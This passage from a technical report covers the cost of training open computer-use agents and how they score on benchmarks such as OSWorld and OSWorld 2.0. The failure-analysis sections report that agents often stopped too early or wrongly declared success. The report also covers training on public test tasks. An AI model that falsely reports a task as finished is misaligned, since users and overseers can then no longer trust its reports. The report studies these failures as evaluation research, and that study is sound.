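| Fara-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64 H100 | 2.5 days | 3,840 | 34.1 |
| MolmoWeb-8B | Molmo2 | 64 H100 | Up to 50,000 steps | – | 35.3 |
| Fara1.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | 32 B200 | About 4 days | 3,072 | 63.4 |
| Fara1.5-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | 64 B200 | About 5 days | 7,680 | 72.3 |

The hardware figures in the first row come from Microsoft's model card, *Fara-7B* (2025), and those in the second row come from *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026). *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the other two agents. *Fara1.5 27B* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's model card published by the hosting company FriendliAI, instead gives six days for the largest agent, or about 9,200 processor-hours. *Fara-1.5* is the safer source because Microsoft's own researchers wrote it, and the difference is too small to affect who could afford the training.

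NVIDIA's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so Fara1.5-9B used roughly 1.8 times as much compute as Fara-7B. Its score was nearly twice as high, but the extra compute can't explain the whole gain because the newer agent also had a stronger base model, a stronger teacher and more varied data.

The reported hours also provide a rough check on the formula. Fara1.5 was trained on about 1.95 million samples, with two passes over the set. Fara-7B reads about 7,500 tokens per step when running. If Fara1.5's samples were equally long, the 27B model processed some 29 billion tokens in training, which the formula converts to about 1,500 B200-hours at 40% utilisation. The reported figure is five times that. The sample length is a guess, but the gap suggests that UI-TARS-72B could have cost several times the $71,000 estimate.

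All four agents were trained on several linked machines. Assuming the same efficiency, one server with eight H100s would take 20 days to repeat Fara-7B's training, or two days to do a tenth of it. At Spheron's A100 rate, the full training would cost about $18,000 and a tenth of it about $1,800.

### Human recordings and generated ones

For MolmoWeb, crowdworkers recorded 36,000 task runs on about 1,100 websites. A browser extension captured their clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, and they ticked off each part of a task as they finished it. A second person then checked each run. Gupta and colleagues also split the runs into the parts that workers had ticked off, which gave them another 116,000 short examples of single skills, such as filling in a form.

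If each run took 15 minutes to record and five to check, 36,000 runs would take 12,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. At $20 an hour, the labour would cost $240,000. The times and wage are assumptions, but even half that amount would exceed the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter agent.

Generated runs are cheaper, and in one direct comparison, training on them also worked better. Gupta and colleagues collected 2,700 runs each from people and a language-model agent, using the same instructions, and trained a model on each set. The first two scores are from shopping tasks and WebVoyager, which covers 15 popular sites.

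| Source of the runs | DeepShop, % | WebVoyager, % | Online-Mind2Web, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.8 | 35.4 | 9.0 |
| Language-model agent | 24.4 | 53.0 | 16.8 |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that people explore and take detours on unfamiliar sites, which makes their runs harder to imitate. The agent also had the page's accessibility tree, so it could go more directly to the right element. The WebVoyager result may make the generated runs look better than they are, because the team had filtered them with WebVoyager's judge. This filtering can't explain the lead on Online-Mind2Web, which uses a different judge.

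Adding 28,000 human runs to 106,000 generated ones changed the WebVoyager score from 67.8% to 68.5% and the Online-Mind2Web score from 22.0% to 21.4%. Someone building a browser agent could probably do without human recordings. The case for skipping them is weaker for desktop programs with poor accessibility trees, where an agent generating runs would lose much of its advantage.

The amount of data mattered less than one might expect:

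| Share of the training data | WebVoyager, % | Online-Mind2Web, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44.5 | 11.7 |
| 10% | 63.2 | 20.4 |
| 100% | 68.5 | 21.9 |

Gupta and colleagues say that a tenth of the data gives about 85 to 90% of the final performance, although by these scores it gives 92 to 93%. The experiment used an earlier version of the data and a limit of 30 steps, but it is still a good reason to train on a small sample before paying for the rest. The other nine-tenths added 5.3 points on WebVoyager, while letting the model sample its actions, instead of always taking the most probable one, added 7.1 points and required no extra training.

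### What a generated run costs

*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of a generated run at about $1. With GPT-5 in every role, each run costs $0.57 for the model that plans and supervises, $0.37 for the model that operates the browser, and about $0.05 for the three checks that determine whether to keep the result. At that price, Fara-7B's 145,603 runs would have cost about $146,000, eight times the estimated price of its training compute.

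The $1 figure is an average over 600 sample runs and includes verification. A usable run can cost much more, because many attempts fail the checks. In the largest source of tasks, 43% of attempts passed. For flight bookings, only 3% did, which would mean $33 per usable run if every attempt cost $1. A service that hosts browser sessions raised this share to 11%, which would cut the price to about $9, before the service's fees. The true prices are probably lower, because most failed attempts broke off partway. The sample runs were also longer than those used in training, averaging about 19 steps compared with 6.9.

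The computers needed to run the browsers are a smaller obstacle. Forty machines, each running four browsers, together finished 600 runs an hour, so the full set would take ten days even if no runs were rejected. The automatic checks agreed with human judgements 83.3% of the time, so some failures remain in the training data.

An agent shouldn't practise sending real emails or buying real tickets, so public websites can't supply every kind of run. For Fara1.5, the developers recorded people using such services and had a coding agent build working imitations, which people corrected over three to five rounds. The six imitation sites include an email service, a calendar and a scheduling tool. Fara1.5-9B completed 71.8% of new tasks on these sites, compared with 18.8% for Fara-7B, which had not trained on them.

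The skills appear to carry over to real websites. In a separate experiment, training on imitations of four real sites raised success on the live versions from 73.4% to 83.4%. Some of that gain could come from the extra training itself, since the comparison model was trained on only a small amount of unrelated data.

### Machines and checkers for practice

Practice on live computers adds another cost. At an assumed 10 cents per machine-hour, SCALECUA's 600 virtual machines would cost $60 an hour, as much as renting about 40 A100s. SCALECUA kept about one in eight of its generated tasks and checkers for reinforcement learning, so a builder should expect to generate about eight tasks for each usable one and to pay people to review a sample.

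A builder can avoid this expense, at least at first. The Fara agents and MolmoWeb learned by supervised fine-tuning alone.

### Dependence on closed models

Most of these projects used closed models to produce part of their training data. GPT-5.4 generated the task runs for Fara1.5, and GPT-5.2 filtered Fara1.5's grounding examples. For MolmoWeb, Gemini 3 Flash generated most of the synthetic runs. Others came from a multi-agent system with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the planner and GPT-4o as the checker. GPT-5 also wrote 3.8 million descriptions of screen elements for MolmoWeb.

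The Decoder's *AI2's fully open web agent MolmoWeb navigates the web using only screenshots* reports that MolmoWeb involved no distillation from proprietary systems, meaning no training on their output. Gupta and colleagues claim only that they didn't distil from proprietary agents that use images of the screen. They did distil from a proprietary Gemini agent that read the accessibility tree.

A teacher also tends to limit what its student can learn by imitation. Fara1.5-27B scored 72.3% on Online-Mind2Web. Its GPT-5.4 teacher scored 83.4%, which Awadallah and colleagues treat as an approximate upper bound for this method. The teacher could often have skipped the page by writing a complicated web address, but Awadallah and colleagues prohibited this because smaller models struggle to copy it.

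The finished weights work without the teacher model, but repeating or extending the training still depends on it. The teacher's provider can also forbid customers to train on its output, so a builder should check the terms before generating data. Published data removes most of this dependence. Gupta and colleagues committed to releasing MolmoWeb's data, code and weights, so a later team can start from runs that another team has already paid for.

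### Who could afford a conversion

Salaries are probably the largest cost of a new recipe. The Fara1.5 paper has 15 authors, and the model card dates the training to January to April 2026. If each author had spent half their time on it over those four months, that would be two and a half person-years of work. At an assumed $200,000 a year, the labour would cost $500,000, about three times the estimate for Fara-7B's data and compute together.

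Later developers don't have to repeat that work. With a published recipe and public data, a small company or a university group could afford a full conversion of a 7- to 9-billion-parameter model, and a determined individual could afford a scaled-down one. A modest company could still afford to convert a 72-billion-parameter model, but one failed run could waste tens of thousands of dollars.

### Running the finished agent

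Awadallah and colleagues priced each attempt at market rates for tokens. WebTailBench is Microsoft's own set of 609 harder web tasks, such as job applications and price comparisons. The GPT-5 agent also receives labelled screenshots and the accessibility tree.

| Agent | WebVoyager, cost per attempt | Success, % | WebTailBench, cost per attempt | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | $0.025 | 73.5 | $0.069 | 38.4 |
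| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | $0.082 | 66.4 | $0.133 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 | $0.316 | 90.6 | $0.595 | 60.4 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | $0.913 | 70.9 | $1.523 | 25.7 |

Fara-7B costs less per WebVoyager task than UI-TARS-1.5-7B at the same price per token, mainly because it takes an average of 16.5 actions instead of 41.3. Its reported success rate may be too high, since human reviewers at Browserbase, a browser-hosting company, put it at 62%.

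Running an agent locally requires enough memory for the model's weights. At 16 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB and a 27-billion-parameter model takes 54 GB. Spheron estimates that Fara1.5-27B needs 60 GB with a short input, which fits on one 80 GB A100. Storing the 27-billion-parameter model's weights at 4 bits per parameter would reduce them to about 13.5 GB, but lower precision can make the agent less accurate, so the builder should test it again.

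Microsoft (2026) describes the Fara1.5 models as practical on modest hardware, but the Fara-7B card lists tests only on workstation and data-centre processors, so laptop speed has to be estimated. Running a model takes two operations per parameter per token, so at 7,500 tokens per step, Fara-7B needs about $10^{14}$ operations per step. A laptop that sustains 10 trillion operations per second would take around ten seconds per step, or three minutes for an average WebVoyager task. Reusing calculations from earlier steps could shorten this.

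At the same ten seconds per step, a rented A100 would complete about 22 such tasks an hour, at 7 cents each. Running several tasks at once would lower the price. An owner with only a laptop can also choose a smaller agent, which will fail more often. Fara1.5-4B scores 57.3% on Online-Mind2Web, 15 points below the 27B version.

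## Measure success on live operating systems

The web tests take place entirely in the browser. An office assistant also has to save files, change settings and move data between programs. OSWorld is a popular test of whether an agent can do these things on a real desktop.

### How an OSWorld task runs

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, assembled 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux from forums, tutorials and everyday use. Of these, 268 need one program, such as LibreOffice, Chrome or the image editor GIMP, and 101 need several. Each attempt has four stages:

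1. Software restores a virtual machine from a snapshot, a saved copy of its complete state, so that nothing remains from earlier attempts.
2. A setup script copies in the task's files and opens the right programs, often in the middle of a piece of work.
3. The agent uses the mouse and keyboard until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.
4. A program collects evidence from the machine, such as a saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and a checker compares it with the required result.

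If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the checker looks for them in the browser's data and ignores how the agent removed them. Some checkers give partial credit, so the overall score isn't exactly the share of tasks completed.

Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, and an agent gets credit for declaring them so. An agent that immediately declared every task impossible would score 8.1%. In the first published results, from April 2024, every model that worked from screenshots alone scored less than that. The best was Google's Gemini Pro Vision at 5.8%, and CogAgent scored 1.1%. A builder using a weak base model should check how much of its score comes from impossible tasks.

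The human reference of 72.36% comes from computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before. Their median time per task was 112 seconds. People who use these programs every day would probably do better.

### What the Verified version repaired

By mid-2025, users had reported about 300 faults in OSWorld. A team of around ten people spent roughly two months on repairs, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Some websites had changed their layout or started to block automated visitors. Booking tasks had become impossible once their dates passed, and some setup scripts sent keystrokes before the program had loaded. Some checkers rejected correct work. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the repaired checker accepts either spacing for the empty line between them.

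XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed the checkers and reworded instructions only when necessary. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed every task, finds that the July 2025 release changed most of the instructions and that XLANG has since changed about another 10%. Scores from the original and Verified versions therefore don't belong in the same ranking, and even two Verified scores from different months may come from slightly different tests.

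The repairs may have changed the scores of weaker agents very little. UI-TARS-72B scored about the same on both versions, and GPT-4o with Jedi-7B rose only from 27.0% to 29.3% with 100 steps, a gain that could be due to chance. XLANG kept the human figure from the original study, though people would probably also score higher on the repaired tasks.

### Open and closed agents on the same dates

The table below compares open-weight agents with the best closed model that had an official score by the same date. The Verified scores come from Yutori's copy of the official results. All the agents are end-to-end and had neither an accessibility tree nor a separate channel for code. The dates are evaluation dates, not release dates.

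| Evaluated | Version | Public weights | Steps | Score, % | Best closed model by then | Steps | Score, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Original | CogAgent | 15 | 1.1 | Gemini Pro Vision | 15 | 5.8 |
| 28 July 2025 | Verified | UI-TARS-72B | 100 | 27.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9 |
| 28 July 2025 | Verified | OpenCUA-32B | 100 | 34.8 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9 |
| 1 October 2025 | Verified | OpenCUA-72B | 100 | 45.0 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9 |
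| 6 January 2026 | Verified | EvoCUA-32B | 50 | 56.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9 |
| 20 April 2026 | Verified | Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 73.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1 |
| 20 April 2026 | Verified | Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | 80.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1 |
| 1 August 2026 | Verified | None above Holo3-35B-A3B | – | – | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0 |

Kimi K2.6 is in the open column because *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent, groups it with the open-weight models.

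One way to measure the lag is to take each closed record and count the months until an agent with public weights matched it:

| Closed record | Evaluated | First match with public weights | Evaluated | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | 28 July 2025 | OpenCUA-72B, 45.0% | 1 October 2025 | 2.1 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | 31 October 2025 | Kimi K2.6 and Holo3-35B-A3B | 20 April 2026 | 5.6 months |
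| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.1% | 8 March 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and Holo3-35B-A3B | 20 April 2026 | 1.4 months |
| Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | 1 August 2026 | None by 7 August | – | – |

The 5.6-month lag would shrink to 3.0 months if Kimi K2.5, which scored 63.3% in January 2026, also counted as open. But evaluation dates can make the lag look too short, because the OSWorld team sometimes tested closed models well after their release. If counted from the dates in the version names of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 (14 May and 29 September 2025), the first two lags are 4.6 and 6.7 months.

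Holo3's lead in April 2026 is also uncertain, because a closed model appears in the official results only if someone has it tested. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are missing from Yutori's copy, but *UI-Mate* lists them at 78.7% and 83.4%. On this evidence, open agents have trailed closed ones on OSWorld by one to seven months.

Yutori's copy ends on 7 August 2026, so most later results come from the developers themselves. On 18 August, Tencent reported 77.0% for UI-Mate-27B, up from 52.5% for its base model, Qwen3.6-27B. That is a 52% reduction in the failure rate. Tencent calls the agent open-weight, but builders will need to confirm that the files are available.

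### How to read a score

A larger step budget can raise a score considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks in 15 steps, 58.1% in 50 and 62.9% in 100. The first table shows it 6.2 points ahead of EvoCUA-32B, but at 50 steps its lead was only 1.4 points. More steps don't always help. OpenCUA-7B's score fell from 28.2% with 50 steps to 26.6% with 100.

Most official scores come from one run, so the standard deviation of 0.0 that Yutori's copy shows for them means the variation wasn't measured. Holo3's 80.4% is an average of two runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. In *SoftwareGym* (2026), ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro attempted the same 244 OSWorld tasks three times and scored 72.6%, 70.1% and 68.5%. Such differences between runs are larger than the gaps between many neighbours in the ranking.

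Who ran the test also matters. Developers usually get an official score by giving the OSWorld team their agent code to run. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website also lets trusted institutions submit their own recordings and monitoring data, so a verified score may come from a run the team didn't do. Official scores can be higher than developers' own, as with H Company's Holo3-35B-A3B.

The number of tasks can differ too. Eight tasks need Google Drive and often fail during setup, so the rules allow developers to leave them out and report a score on the remaining 361.

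The official results show whether an agent had a channel for code, but an agent without one can click to open a terminal window and type commands there. Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4, in a harness without code tools, still downloaded Python packages for editing spreadsheets. A builder who wants to measure screen skill alone should block the terminal or record when the agent uses it.

### The sampling error

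Suppose an agent completes 80% of 361 tasks in a single run. If those tasks are a random sample of similar desktop work, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{361}} \approx 0.021$$

and the 95% confidence interval is $\pm 1.96 \times 0.021$, or about 4 points either way. The agent's true success rate on such work could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 84%.

Repeating the test reduces only part of this error. Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of completing task $i$, $n$ the number of tasks and $R$ the number of runs. The variance of the average score is then

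$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{R}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}\right)$$

where the bar denotes an average over tasks. More runs shrink the second term, which measures luck from one attempt to the next. The first term measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and only more tasks can reduce its effect. An agent that always completed the same 80% of the tasks would score 80% on every run, but its success rate on similar tasks would still be uncertain by 4 points.

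Claude Fable 5 leads Holo3 by 5.6 points. If both scores came from independent single runs, the 95% margin for their difference would be about 5.4 points, so the lead is barely large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Kimi K2.6's one-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far too small to show which model is better, and so is OpenCUA-72B's lead over Claude Sonnet 4. Random variation in the scores could have made both "matches" in the lag table happen somewhat earlier or later.

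The margin is smaller when two agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The OSWorld team publishes its recorded runs, so a builder can compare two agents task by task, which is more informative than comparing their overall success rates.

### Windows and Android

*Windows Agent Arena* (2024) adapts the OSWorld framework to real Windows machines. UI-Mate-27B completed 66.2% of the benchmark's tasks, ahead of Kimi K2.6 at 63.3% and EvoCUA-32B at 56.5%. This appears to be the best open-weight result and is close to GPT-5.5's 70.4%. Tencent's team produced all four figures, which at least makes them easier to compare.

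Figures from different teams can be much further apart. Tencent lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.3% on this test, while Salesforce's StateAct team reported 41.6% for the same model working alone. The 28-point gap is too large to be sampling error, so the two setups must have differed substantially. A Windows score is therefore useful mainly when compared with the score of a base model that the same team ran in the same way.

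AndroidWorld applies the same approach to a live phone system. The 35-billion-parameter Holo3.1 agent may hold the best open result. H Company reports a score of 79.3%, and LLM Reference's *Holo3.1-35B-A3B* lists the same figure.

### Are the tasks too short?

Most OSWorld tasks take fewer than ten clicks, text entries or keyboard commands if done efficiently. According to Epoch AI, the median is six, and only about 5% take more than 50. A typical task is filling the background of an image with green. An agent that does well on such short tasks may still be unable to run an office process unattended.

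A low score on the test is still informative, because long jobs consist largely of short ones and an agent that fails half of the short tasks is not ready for longer work. Tencent's results on its own test, OSWorkerBench, suggest that a high score is much less informative. OSWorkerBench has 100 office tasks, nearly all of which need at least two applications, and Kimi K2.6 took a median of 68 turns per attempt.

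| Agent | OSWorld-Verified, % | OSWorkerBench, tasks fully completed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4 | 62.0 |
| UI-Mate-27B | 77.0 | 41.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1 | 40.7 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 56.7 | 16.0 |

UI-Mate-27B trails Claude Opus 4.8 by 6.4 points on the short tasks and by 21 on the long ones. Tencent had no reason to make its own agent look worse, so the wider gap is fairly credible. A lag of a few months on OSWorld may therefore correspond to a longer lag on work that lasts hours, such as the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* entry.

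Results also depend on the operating system. In *OS-Omni* (2026), the leading closed models beat people on Linux but were well behind them on macOS and iOS.

### Errors in the tasks

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, according to Epoch AI. One checker's answer for a median price is 24.93, but Epoch calculated 25.27. Another requires a car rental to start and end at noon, though the instruction gives no time. Other checkers are too lenient. If the user asks to zoom out a little, an agent can shrink the spreadsheet to an unreadable 10% and still pass. Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites, which can change at any time.

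These errors affect every agent, so they distort comparisons between agents less than they distort the scores themselves. They matter more when comparing high-scoring agents. With 10% of the tasks faulty, an agent that does everything correctly could score around 90%, and the remaining differences between leading agents may depend on which ones guess what a faulty checker accepts. Ambiguous instructions have a similar effect. Epoch's two reviewers disagreed about what "align the first textbox" meant in one task, and a capable agent could reasonably choose the wrong reading.

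### Tasks that need no mouse

Epoch AI estimates that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, and can replace much of the screen work in another 30% with commands and Python scripts. A rising score may therefore reflect better programming rather than better use of the screen.

But the objection has a limit. Suppose an agent completed all of these tasks and nothing else. It would score about 45%. Holo3 scored 80.4%, so if Epoch's estimates are right, it must have completed at least

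$$\frac{80.4 - 45}{55} \approx 64\%$$

of the tasks that depend mostly on the screen. The same calculation gives at least 21% for EvoCUA-32B and nothing useful for OpenCUA-72B, whose score was 45.0%. These are minimums, and the real shares are probably higher because no agent is likely to complete every scriptable task.

### Training on the test

OSWorld's tasks and checkers are public, so developers can train on them. Du, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so openly in *ComputerSD*, training on 222 tasks and holding out 139 Chrome and multi-application tasks to test performance on unfamiliar work.

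They compared ordinary GRPO, which uses only the final reward, with a method that also gives feedback on every step. After each action, a second model compares the screens before and after it, scores the step and writes advice on what the agent should have done. The agent then recalculates the probability of each token it wrote, this time with the advice in its input. If $\delta$ is the resulting change in a token's log-probability and $s$ is the step's score, the training signal for that token is

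$$\sigma(5s\delta)\, s\delta$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose the score is 1. If the advice raises a token's log-probability by 0.4, the weight $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88. If it lowers the log-probability by 0.4, the weight is only 0.12. The method therefore largely ignores advice that would discourage a step that the second model judged correct. The finished agent works without the second model.

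These are the average scores over three runs:

| Score, % | 222 training tasks | 139 held-out tasks | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 40.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 |
| With GRPO | 48.2 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| With ComputerSD | 47.5 | 27.5 | 24.5 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 47.3 | 31.6 | 24.4 |
| With GRPO | 52.2 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| With ComputerSD | 55.7 | 35.4 | 27.8 |

GRPO training raised Qwen3-VL's score on all 361 tasks from 33.8% to 37.9%, but the whole gain came from tasks used in training. On held-out tasks, both models did slightly worse, by margins small enough to be due to chance. Reporting only the overall score would make the 4.1-point gain look like general improvement.

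ComputerSD improved results on Windows and on held-out tasks, where the gains were 4.5 and 3.8 points. This suggests training on some OSWorld tasks can teach skills that carry over to others. The held-out gains are less certain than they look, because Du and colleagues also trained the second model on attempts at OSWorld tasks. EvoCUA-8B's 47.9% on all 361 tasks is still not comparable with OpenCUA-72B's 45.0%, because Wang and colleagues excluded OSWorld tasks from OpenCUA's training data.

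The EvoCUA and SCALECUA teams removed exact copies of test tasks from their training data, but thousands of generated tasks in the same programs, with similar checkers, can still prepare an agent for this particular test. A builder can check for this by keeping whole applications out of training and comparing gains on those applications with gains on the rest.

A high score on OSWorld may not carry over to a newer test. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld but 28.9% on *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a harder test that also evaluates the agent's process. The best open-weight model scored 55.1% on OSWorld-Pro, and the best model overall scored 77.7%. MiniMax M3's drop could come from harder tasks, different scoring or training that was too close to OSWorld, and the scores alone don't show which.

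## Find out where and why the agent fails

MiniMax M3's score dropped on OSWorld-Pro, and open models also scored much lower on three other tests from 2026 than on OSWorld-Verified. The recorded attempts show where the agents failed.

### A thousand tasks in 33 programs

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs. Some of the programs, such as LibreOffice Calc, also appear in OSWorld, but many don't, including the music-notation program MuseScore and the reference manager Zotero. Language models wrote the tasks, the starting files and the checkers, which read a program's saved files or internal data.

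In one Zotero task, the agent has to create a collection called Papers, with Vision inside it and Object Detection inside Vision. The checks confirm that all three collections exist and that each is in the right place. Tasks have 6.9 checks on average, and the agent completes a task only if it passes every one. The table shows the results alongside OSWorld-Verified scores published elsewhere, which Wei and colleagues did not rerun.

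| Model | OSWorld-Verified, % | OpenComputer, tasks completed, % | OpenComputer, average share of checks passed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 88.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5 | 64.4 | 76.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.2 | 32.3 | 59.4 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1 | 10.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8 | 7.8 | 31.7 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 52.3 | 5.7 | 27.8 |

Kimi K2.6 kept four fifths of its OSWorld-Verified score, EvoCUA-8B about a quarter and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B about a ninth. Strict scoring can't explain all of these drops, because GUI-Owl-1.5-8B gets only 27.8%, about half its OSWorld-Verified score, even with credit for every check it passed. That credit overstates what the agent did, since some checks pass before it has done anything. One MuseScore task, for example, includes a check that the original file still exists.

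### Workflows that take people hours

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) followed in June. Its 108 workflows take people a median of 1.6 hours and run on a real desktop with 31 imitation web services, such as email, banking and team chat. In some tasks new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information. Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints, and the binary score counts a workflow only if the agent passes all of them.

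The models worked from screenshots, with a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, % | OSWorld 2.0, binary, % | OSWorld 2.0, partial, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 4.6 | 22.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1 | 4.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 73.3 | 2.8 | 21.5 |

MiniMax M3's score of 4.6% means it completed five of the 108 workflows. All five take a person less than 137 minutes, and it completed none of the 38 longer ones. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also failed all 17 of the longest workflows.

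The conditions slightly favoured the closed models. Qwen 3.7-Plus ran without written reasoning, and MiniMax M3 could write only half as many tokens at a time as the others. Claude Opus 4.8 could also issue several actions per step, though it still completed 18.5% of tasks when limited to one. The OpenGCUA harness later raised completion rates by letting models write code, so the scores are not a fixed limit.

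### Six platforms

*OS-Omni*, released in November, has 48 tasks on each of six platforms and 12 workflows in which the agent moves files between a desktop and an Android phone. People new to the tasks needed 67.5 steps on average, compared with 15 for OSWorld. These are the completion rates, with the average of the seven groups of tasks in the last row:

| Tasks completed, % | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Qwen 3.8 27B |
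|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6 | 85.4 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 62.5 | 22.9 | 6.3 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 54.2 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Web | 76.9 | 70.8 | 22.9 | 45.8 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Android | 72.6 | 81.3 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 41.7 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 77.3 | 68.5 | 30.4 | 23.5 | 22.0 | 1.2 |

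On Linux, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 come fairly close to people. On macOS and iOS, none of the open models reaches 17%.

The open models tested in OSWorld 2.0 and OS-Omni are general-purpose, so these scores don't directly measure specialised agents such as Holo3 or EvoCUA. In Tencent's office test, however, the company's specialised agent UI-Mate-27B completed almost exactly as many of the long tasks as Kimi K2.6. A good specialised agent might therefore also score close to Kimi K2.6 on OSWorld 2.0, but its builder would have to run the test to find out.

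### What goes wrong during an attempt

XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 label the problems in each OSWorld 2.0 attempt, and people verified the labels. One attempt can have several problems.

| Share of attempts with the problem, % | MiniMax M3 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Final result plausible but not exactly right | 95.4 | 84.3 |
| Repeated retries without progress | 95.4 | 90.7 |
| Lost track of the goal or its conditions | 81.5 | 53.7 |
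| Stopped too early or wrongly declared success | 75.0 | 79.6 |
| Misread the screen or missed a target | 61.1 | 46.3 |
| Ran out of steps or time | 31.5 | 24.1 |
| Possible fault in the environment or scoring | 30.6 | 39.8 |

The open and closed models differ most in keeping track of the goal, where the gap is 28 points. The last row is a reason for caution, because some attempts may have been scored too low.

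#### Misplaced clicks and typing

Some failures happen because the agent puts input in the wrong place. In a spreadsheet task described by Wei and colleagues, an agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed both words into one. The result looks almost right in a screenshot. In an OSWorld 2.0 puzzle, GPT-5.5 repeatedly tried to drag pieces into place and never finished the level. More grounding data may help with such errors, but it does little for the other types.

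#### Information lost between applications

Related pieces of information can appear far apart in a run, as in a reimbursement task in OSWorld 2.0. The agent read the account codes in a policy document at step 9, found the employee number in an old expense report at step 139, and checked the bank charges at step 249. It began filling in the new report at step 290 and submitted it at step 492. The submitted report assigned a daily allowance to the wrong location and was missing some images from its attachments, and the agent scored 0.76.

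MiniMax M3 lost much more in a recruitment task. It identified the applicants correctly but delivered only one of the expected CVs, missing some that came by email and others behind links or passwords. A builder can reduce such losses by having the agent keep a written list of required items and check off each one.

#### Work that looks finished but isn't saved

OS-Omni reports many attempts in which the screen looked right but the agent had not saved, exported or sent the result. One of its Windows tasks is to filter a network recording in Wireshark and save the filtered packets to a new file. An agent that only applied the filter would have the right packets on the screen but would not have created the file.

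Saving in the wrong form causes the same problem. GPT-5.5 watched a tutorial on animating slides and identified the right techniques, but produced a series of rendered pictures when the task required editable slide objects.

Screenshots are therefore poor evidence of success. Wei and colleagues had people assess 120 attempts. The checkers, which read the underlying data, agreed with those people on 113, while a language model judging from the screenshots and the agent's record agreed on only 95. The harness tries to save the file after the agent stops, so OpenComputer's results probably omit some failures that an unattended agent would cause by not saving.

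#### Pop-ups and delays

On a hotel-booking site in OSWorld 2.0, a promotional pop-up keeps moving. The agent locates the close button correctly, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. A better model would miss too if it were no faster. Kimi K2.6 took 33 seconds per step on OpenComputer, which is a long time when the target is moving. Neither MiniMax M3 nor Qwen 3.7-Plus completed any of the six OSWorld 2.0 tasks in which the screen changes constantly.

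Ordinary delays can also cause errors. In OS-Omni, agents acted before a page had loaded or typed into a dialog box that had just opened. A harness can prevent some of these errors by taking another screenshot immediately before a click and cancelling it if the target has moved.

#### Changes missed during the task

One purchase-order task starts with budget rules and a list of approved vendors in a team chat. While the agent works, one message makes an exception for an item, and a later one raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the corrections, but it missed a late approval, recorded rejected purchases in the log, and altered a row it should have left alone. It completed none of the ten tasks of this type, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed three each.

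Sometimes only the user can supply the missing information. In one visa task, the financial certificate shows $12,000 but the programme costs $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate, while weaker models submitted the incomplete application. If an unattended agent has nobody to ask, it should stop and report the problem.

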